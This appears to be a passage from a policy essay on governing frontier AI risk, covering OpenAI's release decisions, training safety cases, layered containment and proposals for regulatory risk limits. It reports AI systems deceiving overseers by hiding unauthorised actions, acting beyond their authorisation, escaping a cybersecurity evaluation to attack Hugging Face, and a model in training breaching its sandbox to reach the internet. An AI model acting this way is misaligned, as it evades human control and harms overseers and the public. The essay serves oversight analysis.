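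Since GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, OpenAI was choosing between two versions of a product, not between a product and nothing. The company with the agent can use the same reasoning. Suppose a new version would earn $6 a task instead of $5. If it deletes customers' data one extra time in 50,000 tasks, the losses cancel the whole gain. A developer can tell, without knowing how often either version fails, that a clear rise in unauthorised actions outweighs a modest improvement.

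Deception strengthens the case for waiting, because people learn how often an agent fails partly from the agent's own reports. Monitoring that depends on those reports is less reliable when the agent is deceptive, which is when the company needs it most. If the agent hides half of its unauthorised actions, for example, a company log based on its reports will show half the true rate.

OpenAI could also easily reverse its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to find the cause of the behavior, retrain the model to behave correctly and use the same base model for later versions.

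The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes refuse a release, but outsiders can't tell what standard it applies. AISI had found GPT-6 Astra acting outside its authorisation too, and OpenAI released that model. The newer model may have done much worse in OpenAI's own tests, and it would have reached the public inside ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, so there may be a good reason for the different decisions. But without published results for both models on the same test, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both. OpenAI was also under unusual public pressure that month, so its decision is weak evidence of what it would do under less pressure.

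### Safety cases for training

A misaligned model can do harm before anyone releases it. In July 2026, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after escaping from a cybersecurity evaluation. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns to repeat whatever scores well.

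The proposed safeguards listed by The Indian Express include both training methods and containment. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on a task. They should also track how often it recognises that it is being tested, and stop training if this reaches a set limit. They should attack their own *sandboxes*, the closed environments in which models train, to find gaps before a model does. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and pause a run automatically before it causes harm. The guidelines don't cover a model's use inside the company or its public release.

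*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports OpenAI's proposal that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review each safety case, and that any one of them be able to veto the training run. If three managers each had an independent 20% chance of approving a dangerous run, all three would approve it less than 1% of the time. But they would read the same document and work for the same company, so the chance would probably be higher. OpenAI also proposes that managers who run the training be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews, which gives them a reason to take it seriously.

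OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. It attributes the difficulty to the new complexity that emerges at each level of ability. An aircraft engineer can reuse much of the evidence from the last aircraft because a pump works the same way in the next one, but a more capable AI model may do things its predecessor couldn't, so the old evidence may not cover its most dangerous behaviour.

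### Layers of protection

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company protects against a model's failures from research to release. The company uses four layers of protection: training the model to behave well, keeping it in a sandbox, blocking dangerous actions and monitoring what it does. The usual weakness of this approach, known as defence in depth, is that several layers can fail together.

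IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that a sandbox alone can't contain a highly capable model. The company rebuilt its research systems so that frontier models in training have no live internet connection. Even so, on 20 September a model in training used a flaw in the network settings to reach the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

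According to Mint, monitoring raised the alarm about that model after 15 minutes, but the run continued for roughly another two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a command. This limits the harm from each failure, however often failures occur. But the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the command. If most of the delay in September came from people deciding what to do, a faster switch would have saved little time. The September guidelines handle this better by recommending that a run pause automatically when nobody responds to a serious alert in time.

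The layers also contain harm less well as a model gets closer to real use. During research, OpenAI can keep a model away from the internet. Once employees start using it, they may give it access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages, because it would be of little use otherwise. OpenAI then has to rely more on the model's good behaviour and on monitoring. The frequency of misbehaviour matters most at this stage, when OpenAI still has little experience from which to estimate it.

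### Who sets the limit

Apart from the European rules, the developer makes nearly every judgement described so far. It chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests, and decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over OpenAI's corporate restructuring, criticises this arrangement in the case of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's employees decided how to test an unreleased model, how to supervise it, what to do when they discovered that agents were coordinating an escape, and how soon to resume. The campaign argues that the nonprofit that controls OpenAI must answer for these decisions, because state attorneys general had secured commitments about such matters.

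A developer can also change its own limits. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a model with Critical cyber ability until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, shortly before OpenAI placed Astra at that level, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety rules. OpenAI could fairly answer that in 2025 it expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model, and that it paused its largest planned training run while it strengthened its safeguards. But a company that revises its rules just as they begin to restrict it will struggle to convince outsiders that safety was the only reason.

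Commercial pressure makes this worse. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and that the company's culture put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's 11-day halt and the cancelled release are some evidence against these allegations.

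But the argument about incentives doesn't depend on culture. Suppose a release would earn a developer $1 billion, an accident would cost the world $200 billion, and the developer would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion. Leaving aside what customers gain, the release is worthwhile for the world only if the chance of an accident is below 1 in 200. It is worthwhile for the developer's owners if the chance is below 1 in 50, because they can't lose more than the company has. When nobody knows the probability, an honest executive can easily settle on an estimate between the two.

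Developers reply that they know their models better than anyone else, and that a limit a regulator wrote two years ago might not cover today's worst danger. They also point to outside scrutiny. OpenAI has agreed to give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to unreleased models, training data, source code and staff. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether existing safeguards would detect it. This access should make bad results much harder to hide. But nothing in the arrangement that ITPro describes lets these organisations block a release, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

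OpenAI's other reply is that it can't be much more cautious than its competitors for long. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company cites the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. Critics can accept this and draw the stronger conclusion that if caution puts developers at a disadvantage, somebody else needs to set the limit. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight.

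### The case for numerical limits

A regulator could set the acceptable level of risk as a number, as aviation regulators do. Developers would then know the limit in advance, could not change it when a model came close to it, and would all have to meet the same one. The public would also have a say, through its government, in a risk that it bears. Britain's Health and Safety Executive already proposes that the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people should not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year at any one site. OpenAI's governance framework uses almost the same number of deaths to define a systemic risk, so a regulator would have existing figures to work from.

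It would still have to decide whether the limit applies to each model or to all models together. If 20 frontier models were each allowed a 1 in 5,000 chance of such an accident every year, the yearly chance of at least one accident would be about 1 in 250. Aviation regulators avoided this problem by setting the total acceptable risk first and then dividing it.

The more serious objection is that no developer can show that it meets such a limit. The estimates for cyberattacks described earlier differed by a factor of ten or more between human experts and a language model playing experts, and estimates for rarer harms are probably worse. A developer might then choose whichever method gave a result just below the limit. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests a compromise in which limits on risk help to set capability thresholds, and decisions about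 a particular model rely mainly on those thresholds. The paper also argues that regulators should ultimately set the limits on risk.

Regulators could also set limits on quantities that people can already measure. They might cap the share of test attacks that get past a safeguard, the number of unauthorised actions an agent attempts in 1,000 representative tasks, or the time a developer takes to stop a model after an alarm. The September training run would have broken a 30-minute limit on stopping time. Aviation's rule on braking distance works this way, since an inspector can check it without knowing how often brakes fail. Such limits would not prove that the overall risk is acceptable, but they would be much harder to satisfy with optimistic guesses.

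Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI wants international standards for what counts as good evidence and how rigorous safeguards must be. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the whole industry limit how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

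OpenAI proposes comparing models using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, describes the difficulties. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. A regulator that wanted to use the measure would first need enough access to each developer's models to calculate it independently.
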